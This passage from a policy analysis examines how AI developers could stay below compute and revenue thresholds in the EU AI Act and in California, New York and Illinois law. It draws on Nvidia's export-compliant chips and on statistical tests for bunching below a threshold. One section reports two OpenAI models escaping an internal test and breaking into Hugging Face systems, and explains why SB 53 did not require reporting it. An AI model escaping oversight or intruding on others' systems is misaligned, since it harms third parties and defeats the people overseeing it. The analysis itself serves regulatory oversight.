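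They derived the 15% from the data behind the Chinchilla fit. Loss there varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for an improvement of 2%, which by their formula takes 14.4% more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

However, the exponent of 0.15 matches how only the avoidable part of the loss falls in the Chinchilla fit, and this part is small for a large model. It was about 8% of the total for the 100-billion-parameter model near the EU threshold, so 14.4% more compute would reduce that model's total loss by less than 0.2%. The 15% limit may still be a practical cutoff, but the calculation doesn't show that new abilities appear there. The limit would also create another notch. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and add 14% in fine-tuning, for a total of 1.026 × 10²⁶, and only the original training would count, whereas current state laws count both.

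Small amounts of fine-tuning can also have large effects. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge a method that greatly improved some results with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly changed what open models could do by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute. Some important changes will fall below the legal threshold whether it is set at 15% or 33%.

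### Enlarging a trained model

In *model expansion*, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20 to 76% compared with training a model of the same size from scratch. They worried that a regulator might count the two stages separately, leaving each below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines prevent this by including the compute used to train any parameters that a model inherits.

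The remaining gap is the compute that expansion saves. If expansion halves the compute needed, a developer can stay at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and get a model that would otherwise have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁴, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. But any better training algorithm also produces more capability from the same compute, so a regulator that set a separate threshold for each technique would have to keep revising a list of disputed savings. For expansion alone, they range from a factor of 1.25 to about 4.

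### Extra computation at the time of use

A model can also do better if it uses more computation on each request, for example by reasoning longer before it answers or by making many attempts from which a program picks the best. This computation is called *inference compute*, and none of the thresholds includes the amount used for customers' requests after release.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can match one trained with about 100 times more compute. The benefit then usually levels off, except in mathematics and programming, where they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. In a similar example from *Beyond Training*, a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ FLOP if the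 model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

The cost of using more computation per answer limits its usefulness for avoiding a threshold. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce, one that uses 1,000 times the computation costs a dollar. A company with millions of chatbot users could not afford that for every question, but a customer with a valuable research problem might pay it. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that the expense might make this route less of a concern than expected.

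One proposed fix is to convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then count as 10²⁶ if it regularly used enough extra compute to perform like a model trained with 10²⁶. But the developer often does not control how much inference compute is used. *Beyond Training* points out that the company that trains a model, the company that runs it and the person who uses it are often different, so a customer could push a model over the threshold long after its developer had finished work.

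### How well training compute still tracks capability

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Reinforcement learning has since weakened that relationship. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. It believes OpenAI built o1 by giving GPT-4o additional training in step-by-step reasoning.

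| Test | GPT-4o | o1, at its high setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (difficult competition problems) | 50% | 95% |

Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published either figure. o1 also spends longer on each answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from inference.

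Epoch AI also cites R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. All the compute laws count this as a 20% increase in total compute, which gives little idea of how much the model improved at mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case, because software can easily check the answers and reward the right ones. The effect on general writing or judgement may be much smaller.

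In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would catch up in about four to seven months if it began at a tenth of pre-training. Its growth would have to slow once a company had no more chips to add, but by then pre-training would be a much smaller part of the total than the drafters of the AI Act had assumed. Tools further weaken the relationship between training compute and capability. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools, without any additional training.

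Large differences in training compute still indicate differences in capability. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will nearly always be more capable than one of the same generation trained with 10²³, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where companies use the most compute. It therefore suggests using compute to choose which models deserve scrutiny and then testing what those models can do. *Beyond Training* similarly describes thresholds as useful for a first screening but insufficient alone.

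Near the threshold, training compute is a much less informative measure of capability. On science and mathematics questions, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a lot of reinforcement learning could easily outperform one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and very little reinforcement learning, yet only the second would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

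## Revenue thresholds and corporate structure in AI law

Computing gets cheaper over time, so a fixed compute threshold gradually reaches smaller companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most common criticism of the threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the compute had to cost at least $100 million, but the governor vetoed the bill that September.

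California's SB 53 sets its threshold by the size of the company, measured by revenue, instead of the cost of the model. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier," according to the copy of the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York amended its law to use the same revenue test. Cooley reports that the original New York law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

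In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks raised the complaint about small companies in objecting to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He expected the bill to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post.

### The $500 million test

California law defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

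*Gross revenue* normally means income from sales before any costs, so a company can lose money and still count as large. The statute doesn't define the term or limit it to revenue from AI products or from sales in California, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have to include its grocery sales.

Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue in 2026 determines its status throughout 2027, so passing $500 million in March 2027 does not affect its status until January 2028.

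A developer's *affiliates* are persons (including companies) that control it, that it controls, or that are under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The statute does not define "control". A majority of the voting shares would surely be enough, but a 30% stake with two board seats might not be. The law firm Steptoe's briefing *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors.

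The next table compares the two levels of duty in California.

| Subject | Every developer over 10²⁶ | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly and explain material changes within 30 days |
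| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Risks from internal use | Not required | Send the state a summary of assessments, normally every three months |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties under the AI chapter | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

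The revenue threshold matters more than the list of duties suggests because, as the last row shows, it also determines which developers face civil penalties. A smaller developer that fails to publish its report or disclose an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that chapter, although staff can sue over retaliation. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million takes on new duties and also becomes liable to a penalty for neglecting the old ones.

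### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois both copied California's revenue test and its definition of an affiliate. They also define a "person", which California's SB 53 does not. In New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the term includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", and Illinois uses almost the same words. A court could use this definition to treat several cooperating companies as one developer.

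Large frontier developers in both states must also disclose their owners. A privately held company has to list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must file again whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, and otherwise every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. New York can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, and the version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed contains the same penalty.

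New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no such exemption.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), crossing the revenue threshold costs developers the most in Illinois, the first state to require yearly outside audits. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result.

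### Six ways to organise a developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss avoidance through corporate structure only as a possibility and name no company that has tried it. Developers have had little time to reorganise, since California's test has applied only since January 2026 and the other two states' tests begin to matter in 2027. The structures below are hypothetical, and most have ordinary business purposes, so a developer that adopted one would not necessarily be doing so to avoid regulation. The earlier illustration put the cost of compliance at $3 million a year, which is a rough guide to what a developer could save.

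A company with $2 billion in revenue might set up a subsidiary with no sales to train its models. This would take only separate accounts and some contracts, but the subsidiary would still be a large frontier developer, because the revenue of the parent that controls it counts toward the threshold. The arrangement may change who owes the duties, since California places them on whoever trained the model, which might not include a parent that only sells it. The affiliate clause combines revenue but not compute, so two sister companies that split the training could each argue that they had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. New York and Illinois could respond that the companies were acting in concert.

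A joint venture is harder to classify. If two companies own half each, either can block the other, and a court would have to decide whether both control the venture or neither does. The revenue of both parents counts if both control it, but if neither does, only the venture's own revenue counts, which may be zero. The New York and Illinois laws mention joint ventures, which confirms that one can be a developer but does not settle whether its parents control it. The partners would have to share the model, the profits and probably some technical secrets, which is a lot to give up to save $3 million a year.

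A research lab funded by investors needs no special corporate structure to stay below a revenue threshold. Money from selling shares is not normally revenue, so a lab could raise $2 billion, spend it on training and still have gross revenue of zero. Under the affiliate definition, an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the lab, in which case the revenue of every other company it controls counts too. Several investors with 15% each would probably leave the lab below the threshold unless they acted together. Being organised this way has no drawback for the lab, but it would have to forgo most of its potential sales to stay below the threshold indefinitely.

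Licensing a model through an independent distributor reduces the revenue that reaches the developer. If customers pay the distributor $800 million and it keeps 40%, the developer receives $480 million and stays under the threshold. The distributor does not become a frontier developer, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models. The developer gives up $320 million in sales, however, so it would choose this arrangement only if selling the model itself cost nearly as much. A distributor under common control would not help, because its revenue would count too.

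Having a foreign parent does little in law to keep a developer below the revenue threshold, because the definition has no geographical limit and a controlling parent's worldwide revenue counts. Crowell & Moring point out that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based. A developer could avoid the laws completely only by withdrawing from three large markets. A foreign parent's accounts may be harder to check, especially if it is privately held. The ownership statements would help, but only large frontier developers have to file them, so a developer that wrongly decides its parent doesn't control it files no list of owners.

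Selling the model after training leaves a more obvious gap. A lab with little revenue could train a frontier model and sell it outright to a company with $10 billion in revenue. The lab remains a frontier developer because it trained the model, and the sale probably counts as deployment, so the lab must publish the basic report. The buyer trained nothing, so it may have no duties unless it later does enough training of its own. If it bought the whole lab instead, the two would be affiliates and the lab would become a large frontier developer. The sale might also push the lab over the revenue threshold the following year if the price counts as gross revenue, which the statute leaves open. Selling only the model also has commercial drawbacks, because the seller gives up future income from it and the buyer doesn't get the team that could improve it.

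### A worked example

An investor owns 80% of a developer with $300 million in revenue and 80% of a sister company with $250 million. The investor then sells most of its shares in the sister company, keeping a 30% stake.

| Situation | Revenue that counts | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| The investor owns 80% of both | $300m + $250m = $550m | Yes |
| The investor keeps 30% of the sister company and does not control it | $300m | No |
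| The investor keeps 30% but still controls the sister company, for example through its right to appoint most of the board | $550m | Yes |
| The investor owns 80% of both, and the sister company buys $60m of services from the developer | $550m, or $490m if sales between the two do not count | Unclear |

Control creates a separate notch. When the investor loses control of the sister company, all $250 million of that company's revenue drops out of the total, even though the investor still owns 30% of it. A rule that counted revenue in proportion to ownership would still include $75 million.

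The sale would be an expensive way to avoid the duties. If the sister company is worth $1 billion, the investor has to sell shares worth $500 million. Fees and taxes of 2% would come to $10 million, more than three years of the assumed compliance cost, and the investor would also lose control of the company. But an investor who already wanted to sell might keep 30% instead of 55% to avoid the duties. Japanese companies reorganised for a much smaller gain, in a tax system that also had a common-control test.

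The table includes the last row because the statute refers to what the developer and its affiliates "collectively" earned but does not specify whether to use consolidated accounts. A group with many internal sales would prefer consolidated accounts.

### Young companies

A new company can train a very capable model long before it earns enough to be a large frontier developer. Suppose a startup begins training in early 2027, releases a frontier model that September and earns $100 million by the end of the year. In 2028 it earns $700 million. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, 16 months after the release. Until then, it needs no safety framework and faces no civil penalty for failing to report an incident. Illinois's audit duty begins in April 2029. The law allows this delay, so the startup has not avoided any obligation.

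*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer that a company-size threshold might miss. The report was published in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, so the example is not evidence that DeepSeek arranged its business around the law's revenue test. Identifying the developers that the test now misses would require knowing both their revenue and their training compute, and the basic report on a new model does not have to include either figure.

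A company heading for $510 million could deliberately stay in the lower tier for another year by starting some contracts in January instead of December and finishing the year at $495 million. This costs little, but a fast-growing company can do it only once. Turning customers away costs more. A developer that could have earned $520 million gives up at least $20 million in sales to save $3 million, which is worthwhile only if its profit on those sales is below 15%. Few managers are likely to find this attractive, because investors in AI companies usually pay for growth.

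New York's original spending test would have covered the startup much earlier. At the 2024 prices Clark used, 10²⁶ operations cost about $104 million, so a single frontier training run would have put a developer over both spending limits. The test would have weakened over time as computing became cheaper. The revenue test, by contrast, can miss a company when it is spending the most on training and selling the least.

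### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company itself the main target of regulation. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base part of their case on the weakening link between training compute and capability. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming. They think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also expect the rules for counting compute to become harder to write. For example, if a developer used a covered model to find a better design, then trained a new model on that design with compute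 below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether to cover the new model. Developers could exploit such questions to keep models just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit their training practices, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a burden with no matching gain in safety. A threshold on company spending removes the reason to shrink or reclassify any one model.

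They also argue that many risks do not come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. It might own a powerful model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weak one with it, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because drugs change slowly.

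Under such a law, a developer could report regularly on new capabilities in all its models, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased models, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the developer's smaller models are not covered.

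One objection is that developers could divide their spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and agencies can already deal with this. Courts can hold owners responsible for a shell company, and can pool the assets of related companies in bankruptcy. Labour law sometimes treats closely integrated companies as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious, since so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. This is reasonable, because an AI regulator would have perhaps ten groups to follow, compared with the thousands of subsidiaries that Japan's tax authorities had to watch. The argument is weaker for a company just under the threshold that nobody is watching yet.

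Spending can also be hard to define. If a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips and its accounts spread the cost over five years, its first-year spending could be counted as either $1.5 billion or $300 million. A company could also classify some of its research as product development. The sample rule does not settle these questions, so developers would have some room to stay below a spending threshold by changing what they report rather than what they spend.

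Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that their approach would cover too little. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a law aimed at the largest companies would miss most of the developers that matter. They admit they have no very good answer, though they believe the largest developers would still need their own rules. In SB 53, California's legislature likewise found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raises the opposite concern, that company-size thresholds can catch big firms that are only exploring AI. SB 53 avoids this by also making a frontier training run a condition of coverage.

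California is still deciding which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this choice among the design decisions the state faces as it puts the law into practice. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations must aim for a definition of large frontier developers that fits "well-resourced" ones. That description could include a startup with $2 billion in the bank and no sales.

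## What the evidence shows in AI so far

Most of the ways around AI thresholds described so far are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence yet that a developer has deliberately kept a model below one. The best-documented avoidance in the industry involves the chips used to train models. US export rules set limits on these chips, and Nvidia designed three products to stay under those limits.

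### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and its policy was to refuse most applications. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) explains that a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both total processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips.

The department measured processing power with a score: trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

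312 × 16 = 4,992.

The limit on the score was 4,800. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for data exchanged with other chips, which was exactly the A100's speed. In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a new version, the A800, with the same score but a connection speed of only 400 gigabytes a second. The company said the A800 met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. The H800 was a similar adaptation of the faster H100.

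A year later the department removed connection speed from the test. A score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls, so they covered the A800 and H800. A lighter form of control began at 2,400 for large chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below that lower threshold.

| Chip | Processing score | Connections, gigabytes a second | Restricted by the 2022 rule? | Restricted by the 2023 rule? |
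|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 was only 1.3% below the lower limit, and Nvidia restored its connections to the H100's speed once that speed no longer counted. Pakistani companies likewise followed the tax kink when the government moved it. Nvidia also stated what the A800 was for, so the case is convincing without statistics.

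All three chips were real responses, because each was slower on the measure the rule used, but they held buyers back to different degrees. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese firms trained state-of-the-art models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. DeepSeek used H800s. The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's processing score and was much worse for training, though its large memory made it good at running finished models.

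In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. Policy loosened in December 2025, when, as Gupta and Reddie report, the administration authorised sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A January 2026 rule lets officials consider applications case by case for chips with a score under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Officials seem to have set these limits to fit chips that already existed.

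Nvidia's behaviour shows that an AI company will design a product around a legal threshold when enough money depends on it. But it is a poor guide to what model developers will do, because they have much less at stake. Nvidia could lose the whole Chinese market for a chip that crosses the export limit, while a developer that crosses a compute threshold has to spend more on staff and paperwork, which the earlier illustration put at $3 million a year.

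### Claude models under 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some used considerably less, and the models below 10²⁶ FLOP included ones that had advanced the frontier. Leading developers usually keep these totals secret. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models need.

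He attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. Other data from the same weeks fit this explanation. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) then published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also falls over time. These curves do not separate the effects of larger runs, better data and better algorithms. But if most of Anthropic's runs stayed below 10²⁶, size alone is unlikely to explain the company's progress.

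McCandlish did not name the models or give a total for any of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. It is still unclear whether he counted synthetic data, failed runs or teacher models. In the earlier example of a project near the EU threshold, choices like these changed the total by about a quarter.

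The forum writer Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that, because the claim was only about "most" models, the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶. Nesov guessed that several versions of another model, Opus, were below that level.

The disclosure is good evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses capable models. The definition of a frontier model reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* excludes any model below that figure, so even a large frontier developer can release one without a report, however capable it is.

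Bunching would appear as an unusual number of models just below the line, and the claim is not evidence of that. A developer that wanted to stay under 10²⁶ FLOP with the least loss of quality would use perhaps 9 × 10²⁵. "Considerably less" could mean 2 × 10²⁵, which gives up a great deal of compute for no legal benefit in California. Anthropic's motive would also be weak if Mythos or Fable is over the threshold, since it would then gain little by keeping its other models below. The company has also asked since June for a lower threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in making the claim, because it benefits from a reputation for efficiency, but a company deliberately staying under a threshold would have little reason to draw attention to that.

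Efficiency gains could produce a cluster of models at the threshold by accident. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for the same quality to about a third. A new model as good as Fable 5.0 would then take about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold. Both figures are guesses, but if they are right, several developers could reach it at once without considering the law.

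### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into systems at the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident did not trigger California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI made it public itself.

According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. If that is the full explanation, it is the most serious known consequence of where California set the threshold. But the statute sets two conditions for reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" (as reproduced by Counsel Stack), so the model must be above the compute threshold and the event must be of a listed kind.

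*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises the four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- unauthorised transfer or modification of a model's parameters
- loss of control that results in death or injury
- deceptive behaviour by a model that increases catastrophic risk

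A break-in at another company doesn't fit the first three well unless it causes extraordinary harm. Deception is a closer fit, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation, and OpenAI was testing these models when they escaped.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to Constantin, OpenAI proposes extending the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation.

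California's review of its AI safety laws, published in November 2026, recommends wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Because the review would change both sides of the test, it doesn't settle which definition excluded the break-in. As the statute is worded, the definition of an incident was probably enough to exclude it, whatever the models' compute. The compute threshold may have excluded it as well, but checking that would require the two models' training totals. Lowering the compute threshold while keeping the same list of incidents might have made no difference.

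According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the same break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act. This comparison does not isolate the effect of compute either, because the EU defines a serious incident differently and also has a lower threshold. A gap in coverage is also not the same as avoidance, and none of these accounts suggests that OpenAI chose the size of the models with SB 53 in mind.

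### How many models are near the lines

Bunching would show up in the distribution of models by training compute. Epoch AI keeps a public database of notable models, which by early 2025 included compute estimates for more than 450 of them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used the database to forecast how many models would pass each threshold. The ranges in the table are meant to contain the true number nine times out of ten.

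| Date | Models over 10²⁵ FLOP | Models over 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023, counted | 4 | 0 |
| April 2025, counted | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2025, forecast | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026, forecast | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |

In their forecast, Kumar and Manning assume that the total compute available for AI will grow about fourfold a year. They allocate 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. They did not account for any reaction to the laws, and they warn that their count could be too high if the rules discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold. Their forecast is therefore a rough counterfactual distribution, made before the EU's duties or California's law applied.

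The number of models above 10²⁶ seems low. Crowell & Moring reported only a handful in July 2026. Interpolating halfway between the forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 gives a range of roughly 7 to 25, so a handful is at the bottom of that range or slightly below it. Avoidance would produce a shortage above the threshold, but so would the efficiency that McCandlish describes, or secrecy, since nobody can count a model whose compute is unknown.

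Outside estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶, which would make the old figure at least three times too high for those models. A typical chip performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knows exactly how long the chips ran, but not which format they used, could still be wrong by a factor of two. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Errors of this size move models across a threshold in both directions and would obscure any bunching below it.

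The database also leaves out many models. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Most models close to the largest of their time meet at least one of these criteria, but smaller ones often do not. Counts of models near 10²⁶ are therefore probably more complete than counts near 10²⁵, which is now well below the compute used to train the largest models.

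### A test with ten models

Even perfect figures would leave very few models to compare. Subtracting one year's forecast from the next suggests that about 15 models released in 2026 would fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and another 15 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Doubling the compute covers about 30% of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. If models are spread evenly on that scale, the number within a factor of two of 10²⁶ is about

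15 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.3 = 9.

Suppose, then, that ten models lie between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without any avoidance, let each be equally likely to fall on either side of 10²⁶. Ten models can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. In 45 of them exactly eight models are below the line, in 10 exactly nine are, and in one all ten are. The chance of eight or more is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%,

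and the chance of nine or more is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. By the usual 5% standard, eight models below the line would not quite count as evidence of anything, and nine would.

The even split is doubtful, though, because smaller training runs are cheaper and so normally more common. At the end of 2023, before any duties applied at 10²⁵, the database had 15 models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and only 4 above. If the number of models falls steadily at that rate, each doubling of compute has about 67% as many models as the one before, and about 60% of the models within a factor of two of the threshold would be below it. Efficiency gains can raise that share further by moving runs from above the threshold to below it.

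| Chance that each model is below the line | Eight or more of ten below | Nine or more of ten below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 4.6% |
| 70% | 38.3% | 14.9% |

If 60% of models would fall below the threshold without any avoidance, a sample of ten would have eight or more below it by chance about one time in six.

A test this small would also often miss real avoidance. If the natural split were even and developers shrank two in every five models that would otherwise have been just above the line, 70% of the models near the line would end up below it. The chance of finding eight or more below would still be only 38% (last row), so the test would usually find nothing unusual. An analyst would need nearly 40 models close to the line to detect avoidance on that scale four times out of five.

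The calculation also assumes that the ten models are independent, but developers often build several models from one main training run. If the ten were five pairs, with both models in a pair always on the same side of the line, eight or more would fall below it only if at least four pairs did. With each pair equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of that is 19% (6/32).

### Telling avoidance from efficiency

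A count of models near the line cannot show why they are there. Other evidence could, because avoidance and efficiency leave different traces.

| Evidence | If developers are avoiding the threshold | If training has become more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Models gather just under the line after the law takes effect | Compute for a given quality falls at every size, with or without a law |
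| Planning documents | The threshold appears as a reason for the size of the run | Cost, available chips and schedule explain the size |
| End of the run | Training stops slightly short of the line and earlier than planned | Training stops when further gains are not worth the cost |
| Places without a threshold | Developers train larger models there | Sizes are similar everywhere |

The timing does little to show whether the law or efficiency made developers' runs smaller. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Cotra and Denain place the break in OpenAI's trend in February 2026. If runs did become smaller that winter, either explanation could fit. Earlier federal rules do not help much either. The 2023 executive order had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until January 2025. That month the Commerce Department adopted an export framework with the same threshold, but it moved to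 rescind the framework within four months. The largest model in the database used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2023 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for 2024, so few developers can have had a run large enough that they needed to shrink it to stay below the threshold. A better test would compare the number of models just below 10²⁶ with the number just below a figure such as 3 × 10²⁶, where no duty begins. Efficiency would not explain a sharp drop at the first figure but not at the second.

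Documents that give a developer's reasons would be the most direct evidence, as Nvidia's statement about the A800 was. An internal plan that set a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP "to stay out of SB 53" would show that the developer deliberately kept that model below the threshold. The American laws do not require developers to file such plans, so one would probably become known only through an investigation, a lawsuit or an employee. The technical documentation required in the EU gives the compute used, but not necessarily why the developer chose that amount.

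Training logs could show whether a developer cut a run short. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, on a schedule set in advance for the planned length of the run. If a run ended at 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a third of its schedule left, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. If the developer had planned the smaller run from the start, the schedule would look complete, but an unusually low ratio of training tokens to parameters compared with the company's other models might still be a hint.

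Comparing markets where the rules apply with markets where they don't worked well for chips, because Nvidia kept selling the full A100 and H100 in other countries while it sold the A800 and H800 in China. Model developers rarely make separate versions for different markets, and instead train one model and offer it in places with and without thresholds. Chinese companies that serve only their home market are the most obvious comparison group, but American export limits have restricted their supply of chips, so if their models are smaller, a shortage of compute could be the reason.

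## Rules that leave less room below a threshold
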